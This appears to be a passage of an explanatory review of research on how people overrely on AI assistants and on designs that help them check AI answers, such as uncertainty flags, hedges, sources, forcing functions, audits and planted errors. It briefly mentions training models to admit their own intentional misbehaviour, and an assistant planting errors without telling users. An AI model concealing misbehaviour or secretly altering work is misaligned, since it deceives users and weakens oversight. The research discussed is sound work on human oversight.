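A person who only repeats the model's answer adds nothing for someone who already has it. The person is useful in the cases where they could correct the model, and those cases fell by about 40%. On one set of plans for AI agents, people failed to recognise 10.3% of the unsafe plans when working alone, 18.8% with Sonnet and 15.1% with Gemini.

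Offering several answers didn't solve the problem. On a test of whether models were lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. They couldn't see how Sonnet had ranked the suggestions, so the ranking didn't sway them. The reason it gave for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the same features of the question may have misled both Sonnet and the person.

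Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't prove the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all the unaided judgments of the agents' plans, so a few careful individuals could have affected the results. The researchers also classified items by answers the models gave separately, which weren't always the same as the suggestions people saw. On two of the eight sets of tasks, the models had web search for the separate answers but not for the suggestions.

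The researchers nearly published a silent error of their own. On one set of factual questions, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but less than 0.1% of the answers given with Gemini's help. Before the researchers corrected the error, it accounted for most of Gemini's apparent benefit on that set.

### When is a second opinion useful?

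A second opinion can correct a mistake only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Sonnet and the people working alone were both wrong on 22% of the items, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. If they gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong, their agreement would raise the chance that Sonnet was right only from 65% to 69%.

On items held back for testing, the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of a model and people (0.41). Someone who checks one assistant's answer with another may therefore be consulting the source most likely to share its mistake.

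Even if people and an AI make different errors, someone still has to choose between their answers. People working alone were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Anyone who could always tell which was right would have reached 78.0% accuracy, far above either alone. But when exactly one of them was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time, so a disagreement shows that there is an error but gives very little indication of whose it is.

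Shi and colleagues tried to make this choice automatically, mostly by comparing how confident the person and the model were. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

Giving people evidence they can judge for themselves seems more promising. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and other evidence but not its verdict. In the quarterly budget example, if a second assistant says only that the total should be 5,100, the user can't tell which total is right. If it points to the cell that says "1200 est.", the user can add up the column to find out.

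## How can an assistant show where it may be wrong?

The assistant that wrote the budget formula could have pointed out the odd cell, or at least warned that SUM skips text. If assistants marked the answers most likely to be wrong, users could focus their checking on those. To do this, an assistant needs to measure its own uncertainty and show it in a way that directs users to the likely errors.

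### Estimating a model's uncertainty

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The answer may be a number ("80%") or a phrase ("I'm fairly sure"), but it is generated text and may not match anything in the model's workings. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that even leading models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully. Telling a model that it is good at judging its own knowledge helped, according to research by some of the same people.

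Another method is to ask the same question several times. Anyone who had seen all three of DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday would have known that it was guessing. A score called *semantic entropy* measures this kind of disagreement. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers agree, the score is 0. Three different birthdays in three attempts give 1.58. The program has to group answers by meaning because "1 January" and "New Year's Day" are the same date.

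Researchers can also read the probabilities that a model computes as it chooses its words, which ordinary chat windows don't show. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities of the letters A to D for multiple-choice questions. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

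Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is harder to compute reliably for language models than for older predictive systems. An older system might choose between "tumour" and "no tumour", while a language model can word the same answer in hundreds of ways, and its answer can be only partly right.

All three methods measure how confident the model is in its answer, so they can find guesses but not confident mistakes. An assistant asked ten times to total the budget column would probably write the SUM formula every time, because that is the standard way to total a column. The problem is in a cell that the assistant may never have seen. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls a model's confident errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only more knowledge can remove them.

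### How much to check, and where

Calibration helps users decide how much checking the work deserves. Discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, helps them decide which answers to check first. An assistant that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is calibrated, but it doesn't show users which answers are more likely to be wrong.

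Suppose a second assistant reports 99% confidence in each of its 90 right answers and 98% in each of its 10 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, since it is always wrong when it reports 98%. But a user who noticed the pattern could go straight to the ten errors, which makes this assistant far more useful than the first for deciding what to review.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies, which require the kind of obscure facts that models most often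 get wrong.

These scores are too low for a model to fix its errors by declining to answer. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, a model that was wrong 25% of the time had to withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%. The loss of right answers became negligible only at about 0.95, which is higher than Yona and colleagues found for any method on questions that depend on knowledge. They therefore want models to give uncertain answers but mark them as uncertain, which leaves the user to decide what to do with the warning.

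### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose an assistant flags doubtful answers. The flag catches 70% of wrong answers and also marks 10% of right ones by mistake. If q is the share of answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that the flag catches and f the share of right answers it marks, then

P(wrong | flagged) = qs/[qs + (1 − q)f]

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are deserved | Errors among unflagged answers |
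|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 6.6% | 3 of 894 (0.3%) |

The flag works equally well in every row, but as the assistant improves, a larger share of its flags are false alarms. With 50 errors per 1,000 answers, there are 130 flags, and nearly three in four are false alarms. With 10 errors, there are 106 flags, and a user has to check about 15 flagged answers to find one error.

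The flags will seem even less accurate than this to a user. If the user's check finds only 60% of errors, as in the earlier example of the checking loop, a user who opens all 130 flags will find 21 errors, and the flags will seem right 16% of the time. With 10 errors per 1,000, they will seem right 4% of the time. At rates this low, it would be natural for users to stop opening them.

Ignoring the flags would also be a mistake, because a flagged answer is still more than five times as likely to be wrong as an average answer in the second row, and more than six times as likely in the third. Someone with time for only 100 checks should use them on flagged answers. But people notice each wasted check, and they never see the larger number that the flag has saved them.

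This imaginary flag is also better than most real ones. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.90. A method with an AUC of 0.79 and the same false-alarm rate would flag only about 44% of errors, so out of 50 errors it would catch 22 and miss the other 28.

Users have some reason to treat an unflagged answer as safer, because the error rate falls from 5% to 1.7% in the middle row. How carefully to check an unflagged answer still depends on the stakes. Lijo calculates that if an escaped error again loses the user 500 minutes, a careful user would spend about 16 minutes on each flagged answer and just under 3 on each unflagged one, compared with 8 minutes on every answer without flags. The flags therefore save about three and a half minutes per answer on average, but the share of answers with an escaped error stays at 1%. If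 the user checks flagged answers just as carefully but skips the rest, that share rises to about 1.6%, and most of the escaped errors are ones the assistant was confident about.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

People respond to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
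|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"I am sure it's" scored 84%. The published percentages are all multiples of four, so each one probably comes from about 25 judgments, and small differences mean little. The third row matters most for AI assistants. People relied on a plain answer more often than on one the speaker was "pretty sure" of, so they seem to have taken the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

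In a larger experiment, 404 American adults answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real ones that Microsoft's search assistant gave in July 2023. For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). Everyone could search the web. The table shows the estimated share of participants' final answers that were right.

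| What participants saw | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still helped, probably because they prompted people to look for other evidence, which could show whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, 34% reported using their own web search after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after an unhedged one.

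Hedging at random helps only if errors are common. With first-person wording, a hedge raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. At those rates, random hedging improves accuracy only if the assistant is wrong more than about 26% of the time, or about 43% with the general wording. These results are exploratory and have wide margins of error, but they show how a study in which the AI is wrong half the time can make indiscriminate hedging look useful.

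The experiment gives little sign that occasional hedges made people careless about the other answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, the general group did about as well as people whose AI never hedged, and the first-person group did better. One participant did say they mostly assumed the AI was right when it seemed confident. Eight questions may also be too few for anyone to learn what a missing hedge means.

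People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the AI that never hedged). General hedges didn't reduce willingness, but they didn't reliably improve overall accuracy either. A company that wants users to come back therefore has a reason to choose general hedges, even though they work less well.

### Matching the words to the confidence

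Hedges ought to work better if they appear on the answers the model is unsure of. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. They got roughly half of the multiple-choice questions and 37% of the short-answer ones wrong, because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence.

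With ordinary explanations, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's judgments did.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models had useful information that their explanations left out. People were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, and more confident in short ones than in a bare answer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

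The researchers then had the models explain each answer in an unsure, a somewhat sure and a sure version, whatever their real confidence. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. But a model told to sound unsure may invent a reason for doubt. One question was about what two carts share after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. In the unsure version, the model suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

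To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The result is promising but simulated, because no participant used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. Participants therefore couldn't learn to trust such an assistant's hedges or grow tired of them.

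Better judgments of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't improve when the wording matched. Most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across these experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People in the medical experiment could act on a hedge by searching the web, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

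### Highlighting the doubtful part

An assistant can highlight the parts of an answer that may be wrong, whereas a hedge at the start of a long answer doesn't show which part is in doubt. In one task from an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the search tool gave a large SUV a very small cargo space, apparently because it had mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. People's accuracy on this task more than doubled when the tool coloured its low-confidence measurements, whether or not it also coloured the high-confidence ones. The average rating for the search experience was 4.2 without colours, 3.9 with only the low-confidence measurements coloured and 3.7 with both coloured, although the drop from 4.2 to 3.9 could be due to chance.

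A confused measurement is ideal for highlighting because the error is a single number that the user can look up, but code is harder. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers at a large technology company each completed three short tasks, starting from faulty code written by OpenAI's Codex. One task had no highlights. Another highlighted the words or symbols to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third highlighted the parts that other programmers had changed when they fixed the same code. The researchers set the thresholds so that both kinds of highlights covered almost the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

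Highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability often fell on correct code. They marked ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return", and missed an incorrect function name. A low probability may only mean that there were several good ways to continue the program. People did no better with these highlights than with none. With highlights based on other programmers' edits, they finished faster and made more targeted changes.

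But a real assistant can't offer the better kind of highlight, at least in this form, because several people must already have corrected the same code. The experiment is best read as showing what good highlights could do. One of its tasks also shows that even a perfect highlight has limits. The only highlight was on a stray "0" that the program added to every result. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover, so a programmer who trusted the highlight would hand in code with an error they hadn't noticed.

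Highlights can also mark support instead of doubt. *HoT* (2025) tested a method in which a model colours the facts in the question that its reasoning relies on. People who checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems were about 15 seconds faster with the highlights, but more likely to accept the answer. Like fluent prose, highlights may make an answer more convincing by making it easier to follow.

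### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Many assistants already add explanations and links to their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 American adults. Each difficult question had two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. The explanations came from ChatGPT, and the links led to real, relevant pages.

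The last two columns of the table show how often a user's final answer would be right at two error rates, assuming the same rates of agreement.

| Answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | User right, if half of answers are wrong | User right, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
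| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. When answers came with an explanation, participants rated right answers 5.52 out of 7 for how well they were justified, and wrong answers 5.51. Sources were a better signal of error because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

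(The first row looks odd because people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer was often the more plausible one.)

Showing sources alone worked best in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, adding an explanation would help more than it hurt, because users would then reject right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. A developer who removed explanations because of this experiment might make users of a good assistant less accurate.

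Most of the 308 participants (189) never clicked a link to a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. They were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Some participants said that links alone made an answer more credible. Links to pages that don't support the answer could therefore do harm, a problem the researchers avoided by using mostly accurate sources.

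A preliminary experiment tested hedges in answers with matching and mismatched citations. Hedges made people check the citations more often and made them less likely to accept an answer whose citation didn't match it. They had little effect on acceptance when the citation did match. So a hedge may be most useful next to a source that the user can open.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The comparison rests on three questions that the researchers didn't choose for the purpose, so people may have doubted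 those answers for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. One advantage over a confidence score is that users can see for themselves whether two figures conflict.

### What an assistant can report about its own work

An assistant can also state how it reached an answer. For the budget, it could write that it had looked up how SUM treats text, was assuming all four cells held numbers, and hadn't seen the sheet. It can write this without knowing that the total is wrong. A user who reads the assumption knows to check for a cell that isn't a number, and "1200 est." is then easy to find.

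Asking a model to report what it did may be more realistic than asking it to confess its errors. Yona and colleagues describe an attempt to train models to admit their own misbehaviour. The models learned to admit intentional violations, but the training didn't carry over to false statements of fact. Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. A model can much more easily report whether it opened a file or ran a search, and if the assistant uses tools, the surrounding software can log those actions without relying on the model's account.

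Such a report is most useful if it separates three kinds of claim: those the assistant checked, those it inferred, and those it couldn't verify. For each checked claim, the report has to name the evidence, because the assistant may have checked the wrong page or misread the right one, and a user who sees "checked" beside a claim has less reason to verify it than if the claim had no label. None of the experiments above tested reports of this kind, so how they would affect users is a guess.

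The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It also says Claude should, like a conscientious professional, be honest about what it did and didn't do and about any mistakes. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, says the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and should take particular care when the stakes are high.

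OpenAI's rule addresses the problem of too many flags more directly, because it requires no warning about a doubt that wouldn't change what the user does. But the assistant often can't know what the user will do. Anthropic's rule covers the assistant's account of its own work more directly, and that account can help even when the model is confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues ask for *faithful uncertainty*, a stricter standard than calibration, in which each hedge reflects how unsure the model is of that particular answer. "I'm confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

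The first edition of the Model Spec, in 2024, also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The benchmarks that reward guessing score the last three equally, at zero. The Model Spec's ranking also puts no answer above a hedged wrong one, while Yona and colleagues would often prefer the hedged guess because it might be right. Which is better depends on whether the user can check the guess. A user can test a hedged guess about a cell reference in a few seconds, but a hedged guess about Asenath's pet is of little use to someone who doesn't have the film.

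## What makes people check when nothing looks wrong?

An uncertainty flag still leaves the user to decide whether to check, and a confidently wrong answer usually gets no flag. Some designs therefore build checking into the work, so that it happens even when nobody has doubts.

### Thinking before accepting

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes users think for themselves before they can accept an AI answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

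In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of the idea with AI advice. In one, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and meanwhile saw a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement. On a quarter of the questions, a simulated AI overlooked the right ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. For comparison, some participants worked without AI, and others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

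| | Right, all questions | Right, when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these questions than those without AI. The three versions didn't differ reliably from one another.

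Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with forcing functions must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, these forcing functions improve accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

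The evidence that users dislike forcing functions is weaker than later papers often suggest. People rated them as more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, which they interpret as a tradeoff between effectiveness and acceptability. But people who catch an AI making mistakes have good reason to like it less, so noticing the errors could have caused the lower ratings.

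People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among other participants. But both groups improved by roughly 20 percentage points on the ingredient alone.

### Which version is most promising?

Answering first is the only one of the three that guarantees users have something to compare with the assistant's answer. If the two answers differ, users see a contradiction they would otherwise have missed. But a persuasive assistant can still lead users to give up a right answer, as many students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, even though every student had answered first.

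A delay gives people time to think but doesn't make them do it. Showing advice only when people ask for it seems even less effective, since people who asked for advice about film details copied it as readily as those who saw it automatically.

Answering first also takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save, but a rough estimate is often enough. A user who rounds the four quarterly costs and writes down "about 5,000" before asking for a formula will probably notice that a result of 3,900 is too low.

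### Questions about an assistant's plan

Users can't practically write a whole report before asking an assistant for one, but some assistants show a plan first, and their design can make users think about the plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts repeated it.

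One group answered questions about what a step in the plan assumed. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers compared that feedback with the planted errors.

People who had considered assumptions missed errors least often, and those who had considered what might fail missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the group that clicked "Proceed". So the main comparison doesn't show that any of the prompts worked better than no prompt, although the paper's abstract says the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

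The prompts didn't seem to make people reject correct plans and drafts. People did this most often with no prompt and least often with the assumptions prompt, but none of the differences was reliable.

A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for participants' traits, appears to contradict the first. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. This reverses the original order, yet the paper calls the two analyses consistent. People also did better on plans with errors in this analysis, but worse in the original figures. Perhaps the analysis counted right judgments as wrong and vice versa. If so, accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions prompt and 48% with no prompt. But the paper also reports conflicting tests of that difference (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33), so it is weak evidence either way.

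Interviews with 12 other people give a clearer idea of how such prompts could lead people to review a plan. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. Participants often returned to the source while answering the questions, including some who had barely looked at it before.

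Asking the user what a step assumes would also help with the budget. If the plan says "add the four quarterly costs," the user could answer that all four cells contain numbers, but would still have to look at the cells to check.

Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't reliably reduce overreliance. A developer who chose between designs by asking users which was most helpful could easily pick one that doesn't reliably reduce overreliance.

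### Feedback on how people use an assistant

Forcing functions interrupt people before they accept an answer. *Metacognitive feedback*, information about a person's own thinking, can instead show them a habit they hadn't noticed.

*Designing Against Deskilling* describes an experiment in which people practised fractions with an assistant that gave a complete answer only if they asked for one. After each problem, some received a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. The message didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Everyone then took a test without AI.

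People with neither feedback nor a reward asked for the complete answer to 18% of the problems, compared with 13% for those who received only feedback. On the test, the first group got 62% right and the second 67%. (People who had practised without AI got 65%, so feedback didn't clearly make the assistant better than no assistant.)

Feedback mainly made people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for one at least once with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked again on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with feedback.

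Rewarding effort had less effect. Some participants earned 10 points for a right answer if they had used no AI or had asked it only for general guidance, 5 points if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. These participants used the assistant less overall, but the reward didn't reliably reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores.

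The benefit of feedback is uncertain. Across all the groups with AI, feedback raised the odds of a correct test answer by an estimated 51%, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a 2% decrease to a 133% increase. The researchers planned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Feedback also didn't make people noticeably better at judging their own answers.

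The experiment was about learning, and the assistant's answers were meant to be correct, so it doesn't show that feedback helps people catch errors. Similar feedback about checking could tell users, "You have used the last 12 answers without opening a source." This would alert them that they haven't been checking, which nothing else does. It is worth testing, preferably with some wrong answers among the 12.

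### Watching for signs of overreliance

Software would need to detect how a user works before it could send such a message. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They asked 77 people to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip with help from an assistant that gave some plausible false information. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers compared these records with how much of the false information ended up in people's final work.

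People who avoided the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, work more independently once they had verified a response, and edit text after pasting it. Those who relied on the assistant too much often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to its answers. Some hesitated and asked the assistant follow-up questions, but accepted the false information anyway. A program that counted follow-up questions as checking would misclassify these people.

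Software could use these signs to interrupt people only when they seem careless. If someone pastes a long answer within seconds and hasn't opened the source, the software could show them one important claim beside the passage meant to support it. It wouldn't interrupt someone who was already comparing the two.

But a quick paste doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since an expert may recognise a correct answer immediately. It would make sense to combine behaviour with an uncertainty flag, because the flag indicates how likely an error is and the behaviour indicates how likely the user is to accept it. Suppose flagged answers are wrong 27% of the time and unflagged ones 1.7%, as in the earlier example with 50 errors per 1,000 answers. Suppose also that careful users accept 30% of wrong answers and careless users 90%.

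| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged answer | 8% | 24% |
| Unflagged answer | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The table shows how often a wrong answer would get through. Interrupting a careless user over a flagged answer would be worth about three times as much as interrupting a careful user over one, and about 16 times as much as interrupting a careless user over an unflagged answer. If the software interrupted only careless users, and only over flagged answers, confident errors would still get past them.

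Liu and colleagues suggest that their findings could make such a system possible, but they have not tested one. Their participants were mostly young people from two universities, working under time limits that made it hard to manage without the assistant. Every task also contained false information, so careless copying was always risky. With a more reliable assistant, the same behaviour would usually be harmless. People may also object to software that records their keystrokes, or learn to stop the interruptions by scrolling through a source without reading it.

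### Random audits

None of these designs shows people whether an answer was correct. Experiments suggest that this feedback can change how much people rely on an assistant, but someone has to produce it.

A random audit selects outputs to check by chance, so it doesn't depend on the user being suspicious. Software could pick five of an assistant's formulas every month and prompt the user, or preferably a colleague, to recalculate the results by hand. A random sample gives a fairer measure of the assistant's accuracy than the errors that happen to come to light. An audit also covers answers that the user would have rejected, and users otherwise rarely find out whether those were right.

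The main drawback of an audit is the time it takes, since it can take hundreds of checks that find no errors to show that errors are rare. An audit that finds a few errors early takes much less time, and may be all the user needs to know that checking is worthwhile.

An employer could also use audits to make people check their own work, but penalties are a clumsy way to do this. Take the consultant who bears only 50 of the 500 minutes lost to an escaped error. If the employer audits 10% of outputs and an audit finds 60% of errors, an escaped error has a 6% chance of coming to light. To make the consultant's expected loss equal the full 500 minutes, the penalty would have to be

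450/0.06 = 7,500 minutes

That is about three working weeks for one mistake. It would give people a strong reason to hide errors, so employers would do better to use audits to find out where the assistant fails.

The closest experiments with AI gave people the right answer every time, which amounts to auditing every output. They don't show how people would respond if only a monthly sample were audited.

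### Planted errors

Airport screeners get feedback even though real threats are extremely rare. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags, then immediately tells the screeners whether they spotted them. An assistant could similarly change a figure in a draft and reveal the change as soon as the user accepts or questions the figure.

Planted errors can also show how many real ones a reviewer is missing. Suppose a document contains 20 planted errors, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found 60% of both, so

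estimated real errors = 6/0.60 = 10

About four real errors remain. This is the number that the spreadsheet reviewers who found 54 of 97 errors had no way of knowing.

The estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors about as often as real ones. In the study of reasoning chains by Park and colleagues, 69% of people reported an error when a chain contained a planted contradiction, but only 39% did when a step was missing. Suppose a designer plants only contradictions in work that contains 100 real omissions. At those rates, the reviewer finds 39 of the omissions. Dividing 39 by the 69% catch rate for contradictions gives an estimated total of 57, which implies that 18 omissions remain when the true number is 61.

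If planting errors helps only by making errors less rare, an assistant may have to plant many for the user to catch one more real error. In Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, people who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of targets that appeared in 2% of displays and 19% of those that appeared in 10%. To go from 2 errors per 100 outputs to 10, an assistant would have to plant 8. If the same miss rates held for AI answers, the user would catch one more real error for about every 33 planted. Immediate feedback might help more, because people also learn from it which kinds of error they miss. But when Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses using bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, false alarms increased.

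The worst outcome would be a planted error that stays in the finished work, so the software should change only a temporary copy and prevent the user from sending or saving it until the original text is restored. Users also need to know in advance that the assistant will sometimes plant errors, or they may reasonably conclude that it is lying to them.

Many experiments with AI have used planted errors to measure how well people check, but few were designed to improve their checking. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest. Participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results, but they saw those results at the end of a round rather than immediately after each task.

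### Following up on outcomes

Some answers are hard to check when they arrive but easy to check later. A user who relies on an assistant's sales forecast for March can compare it with the real figure in April. Software could save the forecast and remind the user to check it when the result is available.

This takes very little time, but it comes too late for the decision that relied on the forecast, so it can only change what the user does next. Like other feedback from outcomes, the result can be ambiguous or cover only the advice the user took. None of the AI experiments described so far tested this kind of reminder.

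### Making checks cheaper

People may also skip checks because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI. They tested this by asking people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and varying the effort and benefits involved. Explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions.

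An explanation is most likely to help if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out. In a maze, for example, finding the exit takes a while, but anyone can trace a proposed route with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph describing the route's general direction would take longer to check, and a reader might do better to solve the maze themselves.

The check also has to take less time than it saves. If it finds 60% of errors and each missed error wastes 500 minutes, it can take up to 15 minutes per output when 5% of outputs are wrong, 3 minutes when 1% are, and 36 seconds when 0.2% are (ignoring the time needed to fix the errors it finds). As assistants make fewer errors, only very quick checks remain worthwhile for everyday work.

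Tests are quick to run once someone has written them. They work best if the user decides what the result should be before seeing the assistant's version, because an assistant that misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

*Visible changes* help when an assistant edits existing work. If it changes three clauses in a 40-page contract and the software marks them, the user can read only those clauses. But the marks don't show what the assistant should have changed and didn't. In the budget, they would show the new formula but not "1200 est.", because that cell stayed the same.

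*Quoted passages* put the evidence next to the claim, so users can check it without opening a link. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one. The software should copy the passage directly from the source, since language models can invent quotations. It should also show the surrounding sentences, because an accurate quotation can leave out a condition that changes its meaning.

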